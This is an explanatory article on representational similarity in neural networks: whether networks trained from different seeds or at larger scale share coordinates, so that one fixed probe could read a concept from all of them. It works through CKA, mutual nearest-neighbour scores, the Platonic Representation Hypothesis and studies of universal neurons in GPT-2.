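# Whether larger neural networks become alike enough for one fixed readout to work on all of them

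## What a fixed readout is, and what it needs from two networks

An artificial neural network is a program that passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through successive layers of simple units. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from a weighted combination of the previous layer's activations. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the network produces the right outputs. In the process, the network also learns to respond systematically to things that no programmer specified, such as edges, verb tenses or dogs. Researchers call these learned regularities concepts or features.

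Because a network learns its concept of a dog, nobody knows in advance where in the network that concept will be. After training, an engineer can build a dog detector by showing the network pictures with and without dogs, recording the activations, and fitting a detector to them. Before training, there is no learned concept to fit, so the engineer has to choose in advance which unit, or weighted combination of units, the detector will read. That choice can work reliably only if the concept is in the same place in every network of that kind. Some researchers hold that networks become more alike as they grow, which raises the question of whether, at a large enough size, one detector would work on all of them.

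The question grew out of an argument about brains. Turner (2022), in *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argued that the human genome cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death, because each person learns the concept of death and it "probably will not form at a predictable neural address". Similarly, he argued that before an AI learns a concept of trees, nobody can write an algorithm that inspects its hidden state and works out how many trees it thinks there are. Sensory inputs differ in his account because the cells of the retina do sit at predictable addresses. Turner also considered whether learned concepts might settle in a constant position relative to one another, but rejected the idea because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. His argument holds if more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, starts out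 like a network with random weights and becomes useful only by learning within a lifetime, a hypothesis that Byrnes (2022) set out in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. In a later post of the same series, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes called the resulting puzzle a symbol grounding problem. An innate drive to feel admired has to respond to a remark by a particular acquaintance, although the genome has no labels for the neurons that encode her or the remark.

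With artificial networks anyone can run the experiment directly: train the same network twice and look.

### Readouts, and a network with three units

A network's representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces for that input at a given layer. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack these vectors into a matrix with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each of $D$ units. The coordinates of the representation are those units, or more generally the directions in $D$-dimensional space along which the network stores information.

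A seed is the random number that sets a network's starting weights and usually the order of its training data. Training with two different seeds, and everything else the same, gives two independently trained networks. Scale means the size of the network (its width, depth or parameter count) and of its training data. These can vary separately, so anyone making a claim about scale has to say which one they mean.

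A readout is a function that turns a representation $x$ into a score, usually a weighted sum of activations:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Dx_D$$

A probe is a readout trained to detect a concept, typically by reporting the concept as present when the score passes a threshold. A fixed readout runs unchanged on a network that was not used to choose its weights. A translated readout is developed on one network and applied to another through a map, a function (usually linear) fitted to convert one network's representations into the other's.

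For example, a layer might have three units and receive four inputs: a dog, a cat, a car and a truck. In the network trained from the first seed, unit 1 separates animals from vehicles, unit 2 separates the dog from the cat, and unit 3 separates the car from the truck. An engineer builds a dog probe for this network with weights (1, 2, 0) and a threshold of 1.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Probe score |
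|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Cat | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Truck | −2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The probe fires only on the dog. The engineer then trains the network again with a second seed. It learns the same three distinctions, but this time unit 1 separates the car from the truck, unit 2 separates animals from vehicles, and unit 3 separates the dog from the cat. The dog's representation is now (0, 2, 1) and the cat's is (0, 2, −1). The old probe gives both of them a score of 4, the car −3 and the truck −5, so it now detects animals in general. An engineer who checked it only on dogs and trucks would conclude that it still worked.

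This is easy to fix for someone who has both networks. Rearranging the weights to match the new order gives (0, 1, 2), and the scores return to 4, 0, −2 and −2. But that is a translated readout, and nobody could have written it down before the second training run finished.

### Grades of agreement

The two seeds above differ only in the order of their units. Other networks can agree more closely, or much less. Klabunde and colleagues describe the possibilities as groups of transformations. Two representations are equivalent under a group if some transformation in the group turns one into the other. The table lists the cases from strongest to weakest agreement, for layers with $D$ units each.

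| The two networks match | Unchanged readout | Translated readout | What someone has to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same coordinates | Works | Superfluous | Nothing |
| After reordering the units | Fails in general | Works | A pairing of the $D$ units |
| After a rotation | Fails in general | Works | $D(D-1)/2$ numbers |
| After an invertible linear map | Fails in general | Works | $D^2$ numbers |
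| In relational structure only | No guarantee | No guarantee with a linear map | A nonlinear map, or a new readout |

In the first row, the two networks agree on coordinates. In the next three, they agree after a map is fitted between them, and in the last, they agree only on which inputs are similar to which.

A rotation spreads each concept over several units without changing any distance or angle between inputs. (The mathematical term is an orthogonal transformation, which also covers reflections and reorderings.) Suppose the second seed had mixed the first two units of the original network according to

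$$y_1 = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$$

and left the third alone. The dog moves to (2, −1, 0) and the car to (−1.2, 1.6, 1). The unchanged probe then gives the dog 0, the cat −4, and each vehicle 2, so it fires on the car and the truck and misses the dog. Translation again recovers everything, with weights (2.2, 0.4, 0).

In a real network, a fixed readout would typically fail by returning close to pure noise about its concept. A random rotation in a space of $D$ dimensions leaves a readout direction nearly perpendicular to where it started, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, or roughly 0.016 for a layer of 4,096 units.

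Actual language models can have rotated twins of this sort. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, describes how to rotate a model's hidden representations and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the output for every input stays exactly the same. Models that use RMSNorm, a common way of rescaling activations between layers, allow any rotation. Models with the older LayerNorm allow only rotations that preserve the direction in which all units have equal values. A model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine its coordinates. Karasan applied transformations of this kind to five models and tracked a score that sorts retrieved passages by whether they contain the evidence for an answer. The score depended on the coordinates, and its fixed-threshold decisions changed at a median rate of 0.26 even though the models' functions had not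 changed. That score is more elaborate than a weighted sum, but it is sensitive to rotation for the same reason.

An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and squeeze others, so it need not preserve distances or angles. If the second network's representations are $Y = XA$ for some invertible matrix $A$, then the weights $A^{-1}w$ reproduce the original scores exactly, because $XAA^{-1}w = Xw$. One might treat such networks as equivalent for the same reason, since a fully connected layer that follows can absorb $A^{-1}$ into its own weights and produce the same output. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains this equivalence but argues against ignoring stretches when measuring similarity. Networks trained from different seeds tend to share their directions of largest variation, and a measure that ignores stretching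 discards that information.

A map this flexible can fit well even when the two networks are not alike. The toy layer has three units and the comparison uses only four inputs, so a linear map plus a constant shift can carry the first network's representations onto almost any other four points, including those of a network that learned nothing about dogs. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that a similarity index that is unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between full-rank representations once the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. For a layer of 4,096 units, the map contains about 16.8 million numbers, and determining them takes at least 4,096 suitably varied inputs. A translated readout's success is evidence that the networks are alike only on inputs that were not used to fit the map.

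Two milder differences can accompany any of these grades, and both require correcting only the threshold of a linear readout. If the second network multiplies every activation by the same factor, the readout ranks inputs as before, but its threshold is off by that factor. If the second network adds the same vector to every representation, every score moves by the same amount.

The weakest grade requires only shared relational structure, not a linear map. Two networks share relational structure if they treat the same inputs as close to each other, whatever the coordinates or exact distances. Suppose one network places photographs of dogs along a straight line in order of size, and another places them in the same order around a horseshoe that curves through well over half a circle. Each photograph can keep the same close neighbours as long as the mouth of the horseshoe is wider than the gaps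 between successive dogs. A weighted sum can rank the dogs by size in the first network but not in the second, because the ends of the horseshoe curve back towards each other. Reading size from the second network requires fitting a nonlinear map or training a new readout on that network.

The strongest grade, shared coordinates, can be tested cleanly only between networks with the same layer width. A fixed readout with 512 weights is undefined on a layer of 1,024 units unless someone decides what to do with the extra 512. Comparing a small network with a large one can still show that their relational structure agrees, or that a map connects them. One way to test whether networks come to share coordinates as they grow is to compare several seeds of a small network with each other, then do the same for a large one.

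### Two scores for similarity

Most evidence that networks resemble each other comes from scores that compare relational structure. Two of them recur constantly.

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN, is the measure behind the main results of Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the paper that put the case for convergence in its best-known form. For each input $i$, find the set $S_X(i)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other inputs in the first network, and the corresponding set $S_Y(i)$ in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

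$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)|}{k}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. It does not depend on the order of the neighbours within each set or on the distances to inputs outside that set. Huh and colleagues used $k = 10$, with 1,000 images when comparing vision models and 1,024 image-caption pairs when comparing vision with language.

In the toy network the dog lies at distance 2 from the cat and about 4.2 from either vehicle, so with $k = 1$ its only neighbour is the cat. The car and the truck are also each other's neighbours. Suppose another retrained network matches the original except that unit 1's activations are a quarter as large. The dog is now at (0.5, 1, 0), still 2 away from the cat but only about 1.7 from each vehicle, so its nearest neighbour is a vehicle. The cat's nearest neighbour is also a vehicle now, and each vehicle's is an animal. None of the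 four inputs keeps its original neighbour, so mKNN is 0. With $k = 2$ the same two networks score 0.5.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, uses every pair of inputs. Subtract the average from each column of the two representation matrices $X$ and $Y$. Then form the tables of inner products $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, in which each entry records how similar one network makes two inputs. CKA is the cosine between these two tables when one treats each as a single long vector:

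$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This formula is the linear version, and other versions replace the inner product with a different measure of similarity between inputs.

The columns of the toy network already average to zero. The dog's row in the first table is 5 with itself, 3 with the cat, and −4 with each vehicle. In the network with the shrunken unit, the same row is 1.25, −0.75, −0.25 and −0.25. Multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 6. The other three inputs also give 6 each, for a total of 24. CKA is this total divided by the product of the two tables' lengths, which are about 16.25 and 3, so it equals 24 / 48.7, or 0.49.

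Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend of alignment between models. They switched to a nearest-neighbour score because CKA measures agreement about every pair of inputs, and they saw little reason to care exactly how similar an orange and Bill Gates are in each network. The choice of score affects how much convergence one finds but not what follows, since both scores share the property that matters for fixed readouts.

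### Why neither score can vouch for a fixed readout

Rotate the second network by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, so that its representations become $YQ$. The table of inner products is then

$$(YQ)(YQ)^\top = YQQ^\top Y^\top = YY^\top$$

which is the table it had before. CKA depends on the second network only through that table, so CKA stays the same. The distance between two inputs also follows from their inner products, through $\|y_i - y_j\|^2 = L_{ii} + L_{jj} - 2L_{ij}$, so every input keeps its neighbours and mKNN stays the same too. The scores of the original dog probe, applied without change to each version of the second network, show how much they leave out.

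| Second network | Dog | Cat | Car | Truck | mKNN ($k=1$) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same coordinates | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Units reordered | 4 | 4 | −3 | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | 0 | −4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 shrunk | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.49 |

Both scores are perfect in the second and third rows, where the probe fails, so a high score is no evidence that the networks share coordinates. A fixed readout can still work when the scores are poor, as they are in the last row. There the probe, with its threshold of 1, picks out only the dog, because shrinking a unit leaves the concepts on the units where the engineer expected them. A stronger stretch, or one that mixed units, could have broken the probe.

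CKA does carry information about readouts that are fitted to each network separately. Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that CKA and some related measures quantify how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree, averaged over a range of decoding tasks. A high score suggests that two engineers, each fitting a probe to a network trained from a different seed, would tend to get similar answers, but it doesn't establish whether they could swap probes.

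This gap also appears in trained networks. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish "similarity" (shared neighbourhood structure) from "alignment" (shared coordinates). They generated pairs of artificial languages whose grammars have the same abstract upper levels but different vocabularies and lower-level rules, then trained small transformers on both languages at once. They fitted a linear probe for one of the shared abstract variables on sentences in the first language, then ran it without refitting on sentences in the second.

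The result depended on how often the training data mixed the two languages within a sentence. With no mixing, the two languages became similar in geometry, but the transferred probe did not reach substantial accuracy even with more data. With some mixing, the probe transferred once there was enough data, and the amount required was inversely proportional to the mixing rate. The experiment compares two languages inside one network, where they can share units and training can push them together. Two seeds trained separately have no equivalent of the mixed sentences, because nothing in either training run involves the other network's units.

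## The view that networks converge as they grow

Huh and colleagues argue that separately trained networks come to resemble each other ultimately because they all model the same world. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks with different architectures, training objectives and even kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", and they get closer to it as models grow and as their data and tasks become more varied. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who know real objects only from the shadows on a wall. In this analogy, a photograph of an event and its caption are both shadows of the event, and a network that models either kind of data well enough ends up modelling the events behind it.

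Huh and colleagues describe a representation by its kernel, the table of inner products between the inputs' vectors, which is also used to compute CKA. They call two networks aligned when their kernels are similar. The hypothesis is therefore about how inputs relate to one another within each network, and it does not imply that the networks share coordinates. They also conclude that a simple, easily found function should convert one aligned representation into the other.

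### Why growth might bring agreement

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence and present each as a hypothesis. One is that every training example and objective rules out some representations, so a network that must do many tasks has fewer to choose from. Many representations can tell dogs from cats, but fewer can also tell cars from trucks and judge how far away each one is. Training a language model may already amount to training on many tasks, since predicting the next word of arbitrary text involves many different skills.

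Capacity is another reason to expect larger networks to converge. Suppose one representation is the best possible for a given objective. Two small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations instead. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it, so two of them are more likely to learn the same representation, even if their architectures differ.

Capacity also creates a problem for the hypothesis, because a network with a billion parameters can fit the same data in many more ways than a network with a million. It could detect dogs by some needlessly complicated method. Huh and colleagues respond with a third reason to expect convergence, a bias towards simplicity. Deep networks tend to find simple fits, partly because engineers often penalise large weights and partly because training tends to produce simple fits even without a penalty. Huh and colleagues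 suppose that this bias gets stronger as networks get bigger.

None of these pressures determines which coordinates a network uses, because reordering a layer's units, along with the weights on either side, changes neither the network's outputs nor the total size of its weights. Huh and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they summarise research showing that networks of the same architecture often reach the same region of weight space from different starting points, but only after their units are reordered to match.

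### The idealised proof

Huh and colleagues also give a proof for a simplified world made up of a sequence of discrete events. Each event has exactly one picture and one sentence describing it, and no two events share either.

The proof is about contrastive learners, networks that learn by telling genuine pairs of observations from fake ones. In a share $p$ of the training pairs, the two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together in time. In the rest, the engineer drew them independently. The network uses the inner product of its two representations, $\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle$, as its estimate of the log odds that the pair is genuine. By Bayes' rule, the best possible estimate is

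$$\log\frac{p\,P(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)} = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the probability of finding $a$ and $b$ close together, and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are their overall frequencies. The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of $a$ and $b$, which is positive if they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and negative if less often. The other term is the same for every pair, so a perfectly trained contrastive learner has inner products equal to PMI plus a constant.

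For example, suppose the events are sightings of the dog, the cat, the car and the truck from the earlier toy network, all equally common. A nearby sighting is of the same thing 50% of the time, of the other member of its group 30% of the time, and of each member of the other group 10% of the time. The PMI is then log(0.5/0.25) = 0.69 for the dog with itself, 0.18 for the dog with the cat, and −0.92 for the dog with either vehicle. If about 56% of the training pairs are genuine, the constant is 0.24, and the three inner products have to be 0.93, 0.42 and −0.68. A layer with three units can produce them:

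| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.823 | 0.505 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.823 | −0.505 | 0 |
| Car | −0.823 | 0 | 0.505 |
| Truck | −0.823 | 0 | −0.505 |

These units draw the same three distinctions as the toy network did, and they follow entirely from which things turn up together.

A second learner trains on captions instead of photographs. Because the observations are one-to-one, captions co-occur with the same probabilities as the photographs they correspond to. The PMI table is therefore the same, so the two networks reach the same kernel of inner products, apart from a constant specific to each, without sharing any data.

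But the proof fixes only the inner products. Put the two learners' representations into matrices $F$ and $G$ and subtract the average from each column, which removes the constants. Then $FF^\top = GG^\top$. For layers of equal width, this holds exactly when $G = FQ$ for some orthogonal matrix $Q$, and every choice of $Q$ gives an equally perfect learner. The second network could therefore put the dog at (0, 0.823, 0.505), the reordering that made the dog probe fail earlier. So even if every assumption holds, the two networks match only after a rotation, and a readout from one still needs translating to work on the other.

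The proof also requires the world to be smooth enough for some set of representations to have the required inner products, since not every table of numbers is a table of inner products. In the example, no layer of any width could produce the right table with a constant below about 0.24. Huh and colleagues call their smoothness condition somewhat strict and expect that it can be relaxed.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that the proof of convergence to PMI explains the convergence measured in real models. Co-occurrence statistics may differ between training sets, and between pictures and text. A layer of at most 4,096 units could approximate a PMI table for billions of items only if that table were highly redundant, and they know of no evidence that it is. Widely used contrastive models such as CLIP, which learns to match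 images with captions, adjust a scaling factor during training, and this changes which representations are optimal. It is also less clear how PMI applies to language models, which don't train on genuine and fake pairs. Even if all these objections were answered, the networks' representations could still differ by a rotation.

A small study of colour by Huh and colleagues illustrates both points. They counted which pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in photographs, computed the PMI, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that the distances between them fitted the PMI. They made similar arrangements from two language models' representations of 20 colour words. All three arrangements resembled a standard map of how people perceive differences between colours. But to show this, they first had to find the best rotation, shift, scaling and reflection for each arrangement.

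### Wider networks agree more across seeds

The proof describes an end point and does not address network size. Experiments that compared several seeds at each of several network sizes predate the hypothesis by years, and they are still the most relevant evidence on fixed readouts.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The networks in each group differed only in their random seed. Across 13 groups, the width of every layer ranged from a quarter of the default to seven times the default, so the last convolutional layer had between 128 and 3,584 channels. The researchers compared layers from two networks using canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer such that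 the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds the next such pair, and so on. Their distance score is 1 minus a weighted average of the correlations.

Wider networks were much more alike. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between this distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Width, accuracy and agreement all rose together, so the result doesn't show whether width or accuracy made the networks more alike. The trend is more convincing because Morcos and colleagues compared 128 random channels from each final layer, whatever its width, which should, if anything, have made the wide networks look less alike than they were.

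Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, using the same shuffle for every seed. In the later layers, these networks were less alike than networks trained on the true labels, and they resembled each other no more than they resembled a network trained on the true labels. Having to produce the same answers was evidently not enough to make the networks alike. That fits the idea that networks become alike more because of regularities in the world than because of the training targets themselves. Even with true labels, the distances between networks in later layers stayed well above zero. The researchers concluded that each network learns "a different linear transform of a similar solution". Cosine and Euclidean distances, which involve no fitted map, did not show the pattern.

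Kornblith and colleagues repeated the width experiment with CKA and ten networks at each width. CKA between networks trained from different seeds approached 1 as width increased, and it did so at smaller widths in the early layers than in the later ones. In a separate test with ten-layer networks, they matched each layer of one network to the most similar layer of a network trained from another seed. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best method based on canonical correlations.

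They also found that networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network. If narrow networks missed a common optimum in unrelated ways, each should be more similar to the widest network than to another narrow one, because two narrow networks would differ by both of their errors, while a narrow network would differ from a near-perfect one by only its own. Narrow networks therefore seem to share some departures from the wide solution, which the capacity argument doesn't predict.

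The other complication is that two seeds may share only a small part of a layer. Kornblith and colleagues examined the directions along which one network's representations vary and found that only those with the largest variation were similarly important in another seed. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. At that depth, the networks mostly shared what they had been trained to output. A probe for something else, such as whether a dog is wet, could depend on directions that the two seeds don't share, even when their CKA is high.

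### From seeds to different models, and from pictures to words

Huh and colleagues made a much broader comparison, with 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They tested each model on 19 classification tasks, fitting a new linear probe for every task, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best accuracy among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and calculated the average mKNN within each group, using 1,000 scene photographs from Places-365. The models that solved more tasks were more alike.

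This result is about competence and only indirectly about size. Of the 78 models, 60 are trained ResNets, a standard design for image recognition, in only two sizes. Within each size, every network had a different training set, so no two of the 60 differ only in their random seed. Many of the training sets consisted of synthetic images, and a network trained only on synthetic images may both perform badly on real photographs and represent them oddly. The experiment therefore supports the argument from tasks and data better than the argument from capacity.

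The best-known result compares language models with vision models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For mKNN, they compared each image's ten nearest images in the vision model with its caption's ten nearest captions in the language model. They calculated the score for every pair of layers, one from each model, and kept the highest.

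The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Models that predicted web text better had neighbourhoods closer to those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched language models more closely. CLIP models scored higher than the other vision models, as expected since they train on captions, and their advantage shrank after further training on image classification alone. Language models that aligned better with DINOv2, a strong vision model, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

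The highest score was 0.16. If two models had nothing in common, a caption's ten neighbours would be a random draw from the other 1,023, and each of the image's neighbours would appear among them with probability

$$\frac{10}{1023} \approx 0.0098$$

By chance, the two lists would share about 0.1 items out of ten on average. At a score of 0.16 they share 1.6, about 16 times as many. Keeping the best of many layer pairings raises the chance level somewhat. Later recalculations of the trend correct for this bias.

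Huh and colleagues ask whether 0.16 reflects strong alignment with noise making up the rest, or poor alignment with major differences still to explain, and they leave the question open. Either way, 0.16 is far from the case in the proof, where two models have the same kernel and would score 1.

Some of the gap probably exists because a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues tested this by using a language model to summarise very detailed image descriptions at several lengths. Longer captions gave higher alignment.

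The trend also depends on the size of the neighbourhood considered around each input. Huh and colleagues built a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models, and varied the size of the neighbourhood. With small neighbourhoods, alignment rose clearly as language models improved. As the neighbourhood expanded towards the full set of 1,024 inputs, the trend became inconclusive. The convergence therefore has more to do with which inputs are very similar than with their overall layout.

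### What the shared content may consist of

Bangachev and colleagues propose an account of the shared content that would explain this. It builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents an object roughly as a sum of directions, one for each of the object's attributes. They write the representation of an input $X$ as

$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big) + \eta$$

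$Z(X)$ is a long list of zeros and ones, mostly zeros, that records which attributes the input has. It is the only term that is the same for all models. $M(X)$ gives the strength of each attribute, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each column of $A$ is the direction in which the model stores one attribute, and $\eta$ is error from limited training.

Two inputs that share many attributes will be close together in any model with small errors, so the same inputs will be near neighbours in all good models. Distances between inputs that share few attributes depend more on each model's own strengths, directions and errors, so they can differ between models. The important term for a readout is $A$, because an "animal" probe has to line up with the animal column of $A$. Nothing in this account makes that column the same in two models.

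To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a network's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. They trained SAEs with 16,384 entries on 30 sets of representations from language, text-embedding, image and image-text models. For most pairs, mKNN with $k = 10$ was higher for the sparse entries than for the original activations, particularly when one model handled text and the other images. With $k = 100$ on samples of 1,000 inputs, mKNN was consistently lower for the sparse entries. Bangachev and colleagues attribute the drop to convergence being local, but the SAEs could also be discarding some broader structure that the models share.

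They also measured how strongly the entries of two SAEs correlate. The numbering of entries is arbitrary, so they searched for the pairing that gave the highest correlation, then repeated the search after randomly re-pairing the inputs. The real correlation exceeded the random ones by thousands of standard deviations. This is strong evidence that the two SAEs share content, but they had to fit a pairing to find it.

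The amount of training data seems to matter too. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and then on progressively rarer ones. Agreement fell as the words became rarer, roughly as expected if sampling error grows with one over the square root of word frequency. The trend persisted when they used only words of a single part of speech. If this holds more widely, a probe for a rare concept has less shared structure to rely on than a probe for an everyday one. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether much larger models narrow the gap for rare words.

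### Limits that the authors concede

Huh and colleagues state that their proof holds only for one-to-one observations, which real observations rarely are. For example, words may be unable to convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and it is not clear that a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases they suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two models align only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and the capacity of each model.

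They also expect convergence only among systems that have to do many things well. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may learn little in common, and each may do better with shortcuts that don't reflect the wider world. Robotics doesn't yet show the convergence they find in vision and language, and they attribute this gap partly to expensive, slow hardware that limits the training data.

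Some of the agreement between published models may come from the people who build them. Researchers often aim for systems that reason and perform like humans, and they favour designs that run well on the available chips. Models from different laboratories could resemble each other for those reasons even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. But this can't explain why networks of one design, trained from different random seeds, agree more as the design gets wider, since the builders' choices are the same for every seed.

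## The view that each training run keeps features of its own

Wider networks trained from different seeds are more alike in which inputs they represent as similar. But researchers who compare these networks piece by piece find that they still differ a great deal in how they store what they have learned. How much they differ depends on whether one compares single units, learned features that span many units, or the networks' predictions.

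### Few neurons recur across seeds

In a language model, a neuron usually means a unit in one of the feed-forward layers, which transform the representation of each token (a word or word fragment) separately. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured how many neurons recur across models trained from different seeds. They kept the architecture and training data the same to give matches the best chance of appearing. They compared five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, two sizes of an early OpenAI model that other researchers had retrained from scratch. They also ran supporting experiments on Pythia-160M, from an open family of models built for research.

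They ran 100 million tokens of text through the networks and recorded the neurons' activations. For each neuron $i$ in one reference network, they calculated its correlation with every neuron $j$ in another seed and kept the highest value, then did the same for the other three seeds. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, and with that many candidates the best correlation can be well above zero even without a true counterpart. To allow for this, they mixed the neurons of each layer using a random matrix, which approximates a random rotation, and looked for the best match among the mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is the average gap between the two:

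$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with an actual neuron in seed $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with a mixture. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. If the mixtures average 0.2, for example, the neuron's best matches must average more than 0.7. The criterion averages over seeds, but the best and worst of a universal neuron's four matches differed by only 0.105 on average, so universal neurons generally have a good counterpart in every seed.

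| Network | Parameters | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 1.26% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 1.23% |

(For GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues also give a count of 1,253 neurons, which works out at 1.27%.)

GPT-2 medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small. It has more than two and a half times as many neurons, but only 1,253 are universal, compared with roughly 1,530 in GPT-2 small. If growth made individual neurons converge, one would expect the share to rise. But size may not be the reason it falls, because Pythia-160M is only slightly larger than GPT-2 small and has about the same share as GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues treat GPT-2 small as the outlier and leave the question open until someone repeats the analysis on larger networks with several seeds.

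Even universal neurons are not enough for a fixed readout, because a neuron's counterpart in the other network may be at a different position within its layer. The search covered every neuron in that network, so it could find counterparts at any position, though they were often at a similar depth.

The universal neurons usually have clear interpretations. Some are active on a single word, or on words that begin with a given letter, and 18 of the 26 letters have at least one such neuron. Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to negation, or to a topic such as places in Canada. These neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally activate strongly. The activations of the other neurons typically follow something close to a bell curve, as one would expect if each neuron added together many unrelated signals.

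### When universal neurons appear, and what they do

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five GPT-2 small networks trained from different random seeds. They ran the comparison on 5 million tokens of text after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, or a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then to 5.71%. Nandan and colleagues compared the reference network with one other network at a time, so a neuron could pass their test without matching in all four. Their percentages therefore can't be compared with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues reported.

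Most of the universal neurons in the study exist after a quarter of the training, and tripling the training adds only about one percentage point to their share. The threshold for counting a neuron as universal matters much more. At 300,000 steps, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubles the share to 11.33%, and raising it to 0.6 cuts the share to 2.41%.

More than 80% of the neurons classified as universal at one checkpoint were still classified that way at a later one. The rate was consistently above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle of the network.

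To test whether these neurons matter, Nandan and colleagues set their outputs to zero and measured how much the network's predictions changed. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, while removing non-universal neurons changed them very little. They describe the comparison group as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the total. It would be very surprising if removing that many had so little effect, so the group may have been smaller than described. The experiment supports the claim that universal neurons matter, but it doesn't reliably show how much more they matter than the rest.

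### Why unmatched neurons can hold matching content

A neuron without a counterpart in another network may still encode something that network has learned. In the toy network, unit 2 separated the dog from the cat, and a rotated version of the network mixed units 1 and 2 to give $y_1$ and $y_2$. The best correlation between the original unit 2 and any unit in the rotated network is 0.43, so someone looking for a matching neuron would probably conclude there wasn't one. But the sum $0.8y_1 + 0.6y_2$ reproduces the original unit exactly, so the rotated network still separates the dog from the cat, using two units instead of one.

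Concepts that occupy more units are even harder to find this way. Suppose one network has 16 neurons that each carry a separate concept, all independent and equally variable. A second network rotates them so that each concept contributes equally to all 16 neurons. Every neuron in the first network then has a correlation of only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{16}} = 0.25$$

with every neuron in the second, ignoring the sign. A weighted sum of all 16 still recovers each concept perfectly.

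Feed-forward neurons cannot be mixed arbitrarily, because each one applies a nonlinear function to its own input. The universal neurons confirm this, since they match individual neurons in networks trained from other seeds far better than they match random mixtures of neurons. But universal neurons are a small minority, and Gurnee and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does.

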